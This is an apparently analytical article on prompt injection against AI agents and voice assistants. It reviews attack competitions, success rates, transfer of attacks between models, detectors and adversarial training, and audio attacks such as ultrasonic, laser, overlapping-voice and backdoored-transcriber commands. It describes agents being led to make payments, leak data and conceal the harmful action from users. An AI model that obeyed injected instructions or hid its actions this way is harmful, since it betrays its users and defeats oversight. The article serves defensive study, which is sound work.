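| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | no figure |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 5.7% | 27.1% |

In the prohibited-actions category, the closest to an improper payment, indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. One likely reason is that agents screen users' requests for things they should refuse, but treat tool output as part of the task. However, participants chose their own targets and methods, so part of the gap may come from which scenarios they attacked indirectly.

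The table shows success rates per user session. The rate per attempt was much lower, at 3.4% (about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Even so, every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour that participants targeted.

The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most did so on nearly all of them when given ten. These rates are far higher than those in the competition because the organisers used only attacks that had already worked. They are closer to what an attacker could achieve with a collection of attacks that other people had tested.

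Most of the successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and one behaviour, but some needed very little change to work elsewhere. The paper gives one example, a single message with a blank where the attacker inserts the harmful request.

| Model | Behaviours on which the message worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% |
| Command-R | 33% |
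| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% |

The message worked on about 44% of behaviours, averaged over the five models. That is a high *U(t)* score for one text, although the paper presents it as an example and doesn't claim it was the most reusable attack. The published rates leave out the Claude models, which were the hardest to attack in the competition.

### The indirect injection competition of 2026

A second competition tested only attackers who, like the stranger emailing the household assistant, can't talk to the agent directly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent had tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or home automation. In 15 it wrote or reviewed code, and in the other eight it operated a computer using screenshots, a mouse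 and a keyboard.

An attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

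Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of them (35%).

Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely because they used records of real coding sessions.

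A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. This is consistent with Davies's view that resistance depends mainly on what developers do to achieve it.

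### An upper bound with two gaps

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, including which tools the agent had already used. They also knew which tool call they had to trigger, down to its details. A stranger writing to a household wouldn't know what the owner had just asked or what the assistant's payment tool was called.

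The bound covers only a single turn. Participants couldn't send a follow-up that built on the agent's response, as a real correspondent could. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their efforts unevenly.

The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the remaining criteria in about 24% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% rate is more relevant for payments. If a household assistant pays a thief and then tells its owner, the owner may be able to call the bank, but the payment has still gone out.

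### Nearly identical texts

Dziemian and colleagues looked for universal attacks by converting each successful text into numbers representing its meaning, then grouping texts whose numbers were close. They found five groups that worked in at least three scenarios.

The largest group contained 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant, that presented the agent's task as a simulation with its own controls. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of scenario and model, so they don't show that one string worked in all of them. Still, someone who can reuse one idea in half of the scenarios by changing a few words can attack many kinds of agent with little effort.

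The other four groups had 6 to 19 texts and worked in three to eight scenarios. The researchers found these groups after the competition, and some participants may have started from the same publicly known techniques.

### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

The researchers also took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models, plus two more. They left out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. Where an attack had first succeeded made a large difference:

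- The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time.
- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On weaker models they worked 25% to 64% of the time.

The 2025 challenge had shown the same asymmetry. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can beat a well-trained model only by exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Better-trained models have learned to resist the simpler tricks that work on weak ones. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the competition may have overstated transfer. The result for Opus 4.5 also rests on only 44 texts.

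If a company that runs agents on several models replaces one model with a weaker one, attack texts made for the stronger model will probably still work. Running two models from different developers gives some protection against texts made for the weaker model, but much less against texts made for the stronger one.

The reruns also show why a success rate per attempt can mislead. When the researchers reran the attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. An attempt in the competition might be an early draft that was never likely to work. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore reflects how hard it was to find a working text, and is a poor guide to how well that text would work a second time.

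### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success. The number of attempts needed for at least an even chance of one success is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln (1-p)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5, *k* is 139. At the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 8. The stronger model makes an attacker work about 17 times as hard, but 139 emails are not much work for someone with a computer.

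Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed, as results for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark show. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual figures are lower, probably because nearly every attack text fails in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts.

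For a company with many customers, it matters more whether assistants fail together. Suppose 100,000 households have the same assistant, each with $8,000 in the bank, and one email has a 0.5% chance of making any given assistant pay. The average number of failures is 500 whether the assistants fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, the actual number will almost always be close to 500, and the households will lose up to about $4 million in total. If they all fail together, there is a 99.5% chance that no household loses anything and a 0.5% chance that all of them do, with losses of up to $800 million.

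| Outcome of one email | Assistants fail independently | Assistants fail all together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that no assistant fails | practically zero | 99.5% |
| Chance that every assistant fails | practically zero | 0.5% |
| Usual loss | about $4 million | nothing |
| Loss in a very bad case | about $4.5 million | $800 million |

If the assistants fail independently, the company can predict its losses and perhaps insure against them. If they fail together, the company will probably see no losses for a long time and conclude that its product is safe, until one attack text works on all of them.

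Real assistants fall between these extremes. They run the same model and receive the same email, but their inboxes differ and models usually choose their words partly at random. If the correlation between any two assistants' failures is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of failures among *N* assistants is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,\big[\,1 + (N-1)\rho\,\big]}$$

With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 22 assistants. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 2,230, a hundred times as large, and with complete correlation it is about 7,050. Even a little shared weakness therefore makes large losses much more likely.

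An attacker can also rely less on luck by first testing texts on their own assistant. If each text has an independent 0.5% chance of working there, 139 private attempts give an even chance of finding one that works. If that text then worked on half of the other assistants, in line with the reruns, one mailing would empty 50,000 accounts and take $400 million. The real share would probably be lower, because households differ more than copies of one test scenario. But no household would see the failed attempts, so a company that monitors customers' mail for attacks would have no early warning.

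Correlation can also help defenders, because one update can protect every customer once the company knows about the text. The update limits the damage only if the company releases it before most of the assistants have read the email.

### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers try to lower *p* by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy such as OpenAI's, which gives text from tools no authority. A developer can create training conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, the owner asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to make a payment. Training rewards the model for summarising the email and penalises it for making the payment.

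The training also needs examples in which the model should act on what it reads, such as when the owner asks the assistant to follow a recipe from a website. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from injection but useless for much of its work. The developer has to teach the model to judge what the owner has delegated, which it can't do from a label alone.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 OpenAI published scores of 99.99% against direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect ones. The shortfall from 100% was almost 300 times as large for indirect attacks. These scores come from OpenAI's own tests and aren't comparable with rates from the competitions, but indirect attacks were also much more successful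 than direct ones in the 2025 challenge.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training goes further by showing the model attacks and rewarding it for resisting them. In its strongest form, the developer searches for new attacks while the model is still learning:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta;\, x,\, a) \right]$$

*θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is a task, and *a* is an attack from the set *A* that the search can reach. The loss *L* is high when the attack succeeds. The inner step finds the worst attack on the current model, and the outer step changes the model to resist it. Many defences skip the inner search and train on a fixed list of known attacks, which takes much less compute, but the resulting model may not resist attacks outside that list.

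A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily fix this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection of attacks may consist largely of one attack repeated. For example, a developer who trained on all 63 texts from a single participant in the 2026 competition would mostly be teaching the model about one idea. Repetition explains why extra examples might not help, but it doesn't fully explain why they would do harm. One possibility is that a model learns to look for one pattern and treats text without it as safe.

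### Detectors

An injection detector is a safety classifier that looks for attacks on the agent. Most are small models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. A business can add one without changing the agent's model, so detectors are also useful for closed models.

A detector for agents has a harder task than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because a fraudulent invoice can read exactly like a real one. A detector that checks only the text can't distinguish such an invoice from a real one, and a stricter setting blocks more real invoices too.

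Two designs check how suspicious text affects a model's behaviour instead of judging its wording. Data Sentinel tells a test model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text supplied with it. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it from its task. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool's text, not the user.

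With the household assistant, MELON would detect that the assistant tried to pay the stranger even when nobody had asked it to do anything with the bill. The test is sensible, but it relies on the model behaving the same way in the test as in the real run.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are a poor measure of how well a defence works against an attacker who knows it and tries to beat it. They chose 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and changed their attacks until they got through.

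| Defence | How it works | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
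| Protect AI | Detector | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether text disrupts a secret task | every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers aim to stop jailbreaks, and the others aim to stop prompt injections. The tests differed between defences, so the table can't show which one is best. A difference of a few points may reflect the test more than the defence.

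The MetaSecAlign defence let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, but 96% after Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had also looked strong on AgentDojo, with attack success rates as low as 1%. MELON did somewhat better when the attackers knew nothing about it, but they still succeeded 76% of the time.

The 90% is closer to the chance that a determined attacker eventually finds a way through than to the chance that a thief's first email gets past a detector. The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for some defences, information a thief might not have. When attacking detectors, for instance, their software received the detector's confidence score after each try. They tested whether a defence could be beaten, and deliberately did not measure how much effort this took.

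Computing power wasn't essential, though. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 participants, with only limited information about the systems they were attacking, beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem, because the attacks got past several at once. For the household assistant, a detector might catch a badly written scam that thousands of people have already received, but having one would be a poor reason to let the assistant make larger payments.

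The study tested add-on defences and specially trained research models, mostly built on models that are old by late 2026. The leading developers have since trained their own models against injection much more heavily, so judging those models requires separate evidence.

### Injection rates for newer models

Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 show the clearest improvement. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect injections. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government testing institutes.

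| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The success rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI made almost no progress on the same test between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was investing heavily in protection against cyber jailbreaks at the time.

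Anthropic was testing its own model on a benchmark it had helped to develop. After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues also gave each participating company the attacks on its models so that it could improve the models. If the benchmark's attacks resemble the ones Anthropic received, some of the improvement may come from familiarity. TechFeed reports that Anthropic had already dropped the benchmark from the 2025 challenge because Claude models nearly always passed it, which shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks can go out of date.

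Opus 5 did even better in web browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. At 95% confidence, this means such attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. That is a strong result for an agent that reads arbitrary web pages, but a company with 100,000 customers would need a much larger test to rule out a costly failure.

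Google has caught up since then. iAfrica reports figures from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker in which attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Gray Swan is outside these companies, so its figures are better evidence of a general improvement than any developer's own results.

The improvement hasn't reached every model. The tracker gives a rate of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download Nemotron and run it without the protections a commercial service may add. A company that builds a household assistant on such a model to save money could make the stranger's email many times more likely to succeed, without changing anything the customer can see.

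Fixed benchmarks also miss what happens when the attacker adapts to the model. VentureBeat reports a test of Opus 4.8 in a coding environment against Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adjusts its attacks. Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, about 14 times the 0.5% attack success rate on the benchmark. The tasks differed too, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced Shade's success rate to 2.09%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 33 attempts for an even chance of success with the safeguards, compared with 10 without them.

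## What does speech add to the problem?

Suppose the household assistant also listens through a speaker in the kitchen. The stranger with the fraudulent bill had to get an email into the inbox, but now an instruction can come from a television, a visitor or somebody at an open window. Many smart speakers have no screen, so the owner may be unable to see what the assistant is about to do.

### Transcribe first, or listen directly

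Developers build voice assistants in two main ways. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply to the text, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. In an end-to-end system, one model takes in the sound directly, as audio tokens or continuous numerical features, alongside any text.

Both designs are in commercial use. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compares 14 voice systems. Six process speech directly, including Grok Voice and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, and at least seven transcribe it first. In the testers' setup, five of those seven sent the transcript to the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, so a jailbreak for that model might work on products from five different suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 mixes the designs. It processes speech directly but uses a separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for tool use.

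| | Cascaded system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the language model | Words only | Words, tone, accent and background sound |
| Where an attacker can get in | Spoken instructions, sounds that the recogniser mishears, a tampered recogniser | Spoken instructions, sounds tuned to the model's internal representation, a tampered model |
| What a defender can check before the model replies | The exact text that the model will read | A separate transcript, which may miss what the model picked up |
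| What a defender can check afterwards | The tool call | The tool call |

The transcript is an advantage of the cascaded design, because a text filter can check exactly the text that the model receives. But *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that, before the system makes any decision, transcription discards everything except the words. If a second voice finishes the owner's sentence, the language model receives a single sentence. A separate program would have to detect the change of speaker from the audio.

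Cascaded systems also inherit the weaknesses of text models. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic voice to read out jailbreaks written for text. Most worked on cascaded systems. On end-to-end models they succeeded only 9.1% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the written versions on text models. End-to-end models therefore have some protection against these older attacks, but they are open to new ones made from sound.

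A tampered recogniser can defeat the transcript check. In *You Are the Trigger*, researchers used two minutes of recordings of the actress Judi Dench to plant a backdoor in two speech models, one of them OpenAI's Whisper. When the compromised model processed her voice, it transcribed her words as an instruction to transfer money. The researchers passed the transcript to four untampered agents in a simulated bank, running on GPT-4o and three Claude models, and all four made harmful transfers. Checking the speaker's identity wouldn't help here, because the right person was speaking. Running a second, independent recogniser on the same recording might reveal the substitution.

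### One sound, many listeners

In April 2017 Burger King ran a television advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper. Google Home speakers near viewers' televisions picked up the question and read out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Within hours Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, but Burger King soon released altered versions that triggered the speakers again.

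The advertisement worked without a jailbreak because the speakers accepted their wake phrase from any voice and were allowed to answer a question about a burger. If they had also been able to order one, a similar sentence telling them to do so might have cost viewers money.

An attacker doesn't need anyone's address to send a broadcast, and it reaches every device at the same moment. An update might arrive in time to limit the damage from a hostile email, but an update issued after a broadcast could only protect people from the next one.

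People nearby may not hear the command. *DolphinAttack* (2017), by researchers at Zhejiang University, carried spoken commands on ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone's circuitry can turn back into speech. Siri, Google Now and Alexa all accepted such commands. The researchers recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound.

Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues then showed in *Light Commands* (2019) that microphones respond to a laser of varying brightness as if it were sound. They gave commands to a smart speaker from 110 metres away, and could aim through a closed window. Google and Amazon said at the time that they were reviewing the research. Manufacturers can cover the microphone to block light, and software can reject a command that reaches only one of a device's several microphones, but a software update can't make the microphone itself insensitive to light.

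*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Amazon Echo would obey commands coming out of its own loudspeaker. An attacker who could get the device to play a recording could control it without anyone in the room. Amazon fixed one remote way of doing this, which used third-party Alexa apps. Alexa asked for spoken confirmation of some actions, but the recording could supply the "yes" as well. The confirmation failed because it used the same channel as the attack, which is one reason to confirm payments on a second device.

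### Commands hidden under the user's own speech

Most of these early attacks needed a moment when nobody was talking to the device. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested hostile commands that overlap with the user's own. They played 11 models a mixture of two voices, one giving an ordinary instruction and the other a disguised harmful one, and recorded which tools each model tried to use in a simulated environment.

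| Disguise | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro preview | Average with the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 81.6% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 29.0% |
| Altered speed | 42.3% | 78.5% | 20.4% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| All ten disguises | 49.4% | 69.1% | 13.9% |

The foreign-language attack needs no special equipment. A model that understands dozens of languages will understand a command in one the owner doesn't speak. In a physical test with three more models, foreign-language commands succeeded in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five metres, which covers the width of most kitchens. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate.

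Gemini 3 Pro preview was the easiest of the 11 models to hijack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the hardest, with an attack success rate of 27.0%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary spoken instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its resistance may come largely from trouble understanding speech, much as small models may resist harmful poems because they fail to understand them.

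Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the tools were simulated, so the table doesn't show how often a real product would act. Liu and colleagues also tried the attacks on a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant. While a user was talking to it, a hidden command made the phone share the user's live location and text the link to the attacker. In a study with 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, the phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed anything. With dialects and other confusing speech, people often heard a voice but didn't understand the command.

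The researchers reported the problem to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, but don't say that either team has confirmed or fixed it. The ultrasonic method from 2017 still worked on a phone on sale nine years later, which suggests better microphones have not become standard.

Their defence separates the mixed recording into two tracks, compares the voices, and blocks the request if the second track comes from another speaker and contains meaningful words. It doesn't need a stored sample of the owner's voice. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless instructions when the background noise came from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% when it came from a cafeteria and 35% when it came from an office meeting. A family talking over dinner probably resembles the meeting more than the park, and owners would soon switch off an assistant that blocked a third of their requests.

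### Can one sound unlock many requests?

Each command above contains one specific request. A universal sound would work with many requests, as the adversarial suffixes of 2023 did in text. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) reported the first such sounds, for a single open model, the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN.

Researchers started from ordinary recordings, such as a song or a child asking a question, and used an automated search to change the sound until the model became likely to produce any of 66 hateful sentences. The search used no written requests, so the sound was not tuned to any of the 140 requests in the later tests, all of which the model had refused without the sound.

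The researchers also searched for a more general version, a single one-second burst of noise that would work in front of several recordings. They made it using four of their five recordings and tested it on the fifth, repeating the process so that each recording was left out once.

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Best sound, on hateful requests close to its target | 65% |
| One-second burst before an unseen recording (average) | 28.3% |
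| One-second burst made with all five recordings, played alone | 40.0% |
| Nine sounds sent as files (average) | 30.0% |
| The same nine, played aloud and recorded by a phone (average) | 12.8% |
| Random noise, with no search | 8% |

Playing the sounds through the air removed more than half of their effect and left the average not far above that of random noise. Two of the nine sounds used a one-second universal burst, and their success rates fell from 25.0% to 18.3% and from 23.3% to 10.0%. Two cases are too few to show whether universal bursts survive playback better than other sounds.

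The model's language component was Vicuna, the weakly defended model family that made the text suffixes of 2023 look so powerful, and the model had no filters. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the sounds transfer to other models. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a toxic answer, and the model had no tools to misuse.

When there was no limit on how much the search could change a recording, the model's speech recogniser often transcribed the resulting noise as a person insulting others or describing themselves as hateful. The less noticeable versions kept their ordinary transcripts and still succeeded up to 40% of the time. A filter that checks transcripts can therefore miss an attack on a model that takes in sound directly.

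Later work reports much stronger results. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* claims that its universal sounds succeed at least 87% of the time when the attacker controls the whole request, and at least 76% of the time when the attacker can only add a sound after the user has spoken.

### Spoken requests against typed ones

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 audio models the same 246 harmful requests as speech and as text. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with an average of 21.5% of the spoken requests and 17.0% of the typed ones, but the models differed widely.

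| Model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% |

LLaMA-Omni was built on a language model that refused most harmful requests, but most of its training to refuse had no effect on spoken requests. Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni's internal representations of harmful and harmless text were clearly separate, but those of harmful and harmless speech were barely distinguishable. GLM-4-Voice, which turns sound into tokens and was trained on a mix of speech and text, treated speech and text almost alike.

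The researchers conclude that audio tokens are the most promising design. Their results make that less certain, because Qwen2-Audio had the smallest gap of the three models even though it uses continuous features, as LLaMA-Omni does. How developers train the model probably matters at least as much as how it represents sound. A business that replaces typed chat with speech should repeat its safety tests, since good results on text may not carry over.

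They then tried eight jailbreak methods and five defences. Averaged over the plain spoken requests and the eight methods, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defence. The best defence, a system prompt called AdaShield that tells the model to reject malicious requests, cut this to 34.1% but lowered accuracy on ordinary spoken questions by up to 6.3%. LLaMA-Guard, a safety classifier that checks the model's answers, reduced it to 35.7% with little loss of accuracy.

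AdvWave, the strongest attack, had a success rate of 96.2% with no defence and 75.9% with AdaShield. Several of these methods try many variants of a request, up to 600 edited recordings in one case, and count a success if any variant works. The averages therefore show how often a persistent attacker succeeds, rather than the chance that a single broadcast works. The models are also old by late 2026, and the defences were designed for text and images, not sound.

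### Commercial voice agents with tools

The most direct evidence on voice agents that can take actions comes from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an indirect prompt injection through audio, in which the attacker alters a recording that the user later asks the agent to work on, such as a meeting, a song or an online video. To a listener, the change sounds like a slight echo. The attacker never speaks to the agent, and the attack has to work without the attacker knowing what the user will ask.

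To achieve this, the researchers ran their search with 100 different user instructions at once and tested each resulting recording with 100 others. On three open models that can use tools, they measured success as

$$S = P_{\text{call}} \times P_{\text{syntax}} \times P_{\text{execute}}$$

An attack's success rate is the product of three factors: the share of runs in which the model called the tool, the share of those calls with correct syntax, and the share of correct calls that ran with the intended details. For an attack on Mistral's open Voxtral Mini that read the user's calendar and then emailed the contents to someone else, the figures were 0.63, 0.97 and 0.96, giving 59%. Attacks on the same model that needed a single tool succeeded in 89% to 96% of runs. The calendar attack succeeded less often mainly because the model, even without a special defence, often asked the user to confirm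 before sending an email.

The team then sent recordings to three commercial agents through the companies' programming interfaces. For each kind of misbehaviour they used 50 recordings that had already worked on a model running on their own computers. Unauthorised tool calls followed in all three cases:

- 65% of the time on Mistral's hosted Voxtral Mini
- 58% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal
- 41% on Mistral's larger Voxtral Small, using recordings made for Voxtral Mini

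The actions included web searches on sensitive subjects, downloads from a source the attacker controls, and emails containing the user's information. The recordings had already passed one test, so a new recording would work less often. The researchers supplied the tools themselves and sent the audio as files, so they didn't test a finished product or audio played through a loudspeaker in a room.

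The attack depends on access to an open model closely related to the target. Voxtral Small shares its audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, with Voxtral Mini, which helps explain why recordings made for one worked on the other. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between unrelated families remains weak, so these results provide little evidence of whether the attack would work on Gemini Live or OpenAI's voice models. The researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft and Mistral.

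Simple defences did badly. Including examples of attacks in the prompt mostly lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points, and asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. A detector that compares the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's instruction caught 93%. When the researchers changed the attack to draw less attention and avoid detection, the detector caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. Running such a detector requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents the model has to rely on the supplier or check the tool call.

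None of these tests of commercial agents moved money. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio agents, concludes that researchers have not yet sufficiently evaluated attacks that begin with speech and end in consequential actions.

### A familiar voice is not a permission

An obvious remedy is to make the assistant obey only its owner. Speaker verification software turns a sample of the owner's voice into a list of numbers, **e**₁, and does the same with each new recording, **e**₂. It accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough:

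$$\frac{\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_2}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_2 \rVert} \geq \tau$$

A higher threshold *τ* rejects more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, for example when she has a cold. This check would have stopped the Burger King advertisement from triggering most speakers. It is much weaker against a recording of the owner or a software copy of her voice, because a good copy closely matches the original. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that voice cloning and replayed speech can defeat their defence for the same reason.

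Banks have faced voice cloning over the telephone. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that he had passed the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice. His success shows that a bank shouldn't treat a matching voice as proof of identity, though one case can't establish how often cloning works. NIST's digital identity guidelines allow a biometric, such as a fingerprint, only together with a physical device that the person holds. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes network, FinCEN, warned banks about synthetic voices and video and recommended multifactor authentication.

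Advice to customers follows the same principle. The US Federal Trade Commission tells people not to trust a relative's voice in an urgent call asking for money, and to call the relative back on a number they already know. Starling Bank in Britain has urged families to agree on a secret phrase. A secret phrase is less useful with a smart speaker, because anyone within earshot may learn it the first time the owner says it.

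Even perfect speaker verification wouldn't establish what the speaker is allowed to do. The software might correctly recognise the owner's daughter, who is allowed to turn up the heating but not to spend the family's savings. The assistant needs a separate record of each person's permissions. It also has to check each instruction against the permissions of whoever gave it, not just those of the person who woke the assistant. If the owner asks for a summary of a recorded meeting, the assistant can correctly identify her, but an instruction hidden in the recording isn't hers.

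*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) shows the difference in simulated call centres for a bank, an IT helpdesk and a delivery company. An automated caller, playing characters such as a disgruntled employee, tried over several turns to talk each voice agent into breaking its rules. In one arrangement the agent could read the customer records directly, and in the other it could only query a separate software layer that returned limited results.

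Restricting the agent to queries ended both authentication bypass and leaks of private data. But callers could still talk agents into privilege escalation, which includes raising a credit limit or lifting a daily cap on transfers. The software verified the caller's identity, but the agent still decided which requests to grant. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an agent had agreed to each request, so their results measure agreement, not completed transfers. They also found open-weight models more susceptible than closed ones.

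A 2026 test of a real recruiting service suggests that a voice agent can resist jailbreak attempts and still accept a caller's false identity. According to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*, the security company Codewall had an autonomous agent attack the London start-up Jack & Jill. After breaking into the platform, the agent used synthetic speech to talk to the recruiter's voice agent, "Jack", for 28 rounds, including jailbreak attempts. Codewall says the guardrails held. But when the caller claimed to be Donald Trump making a $500 million acquisition, Jack called him "Mr. President" and didn't question the story.

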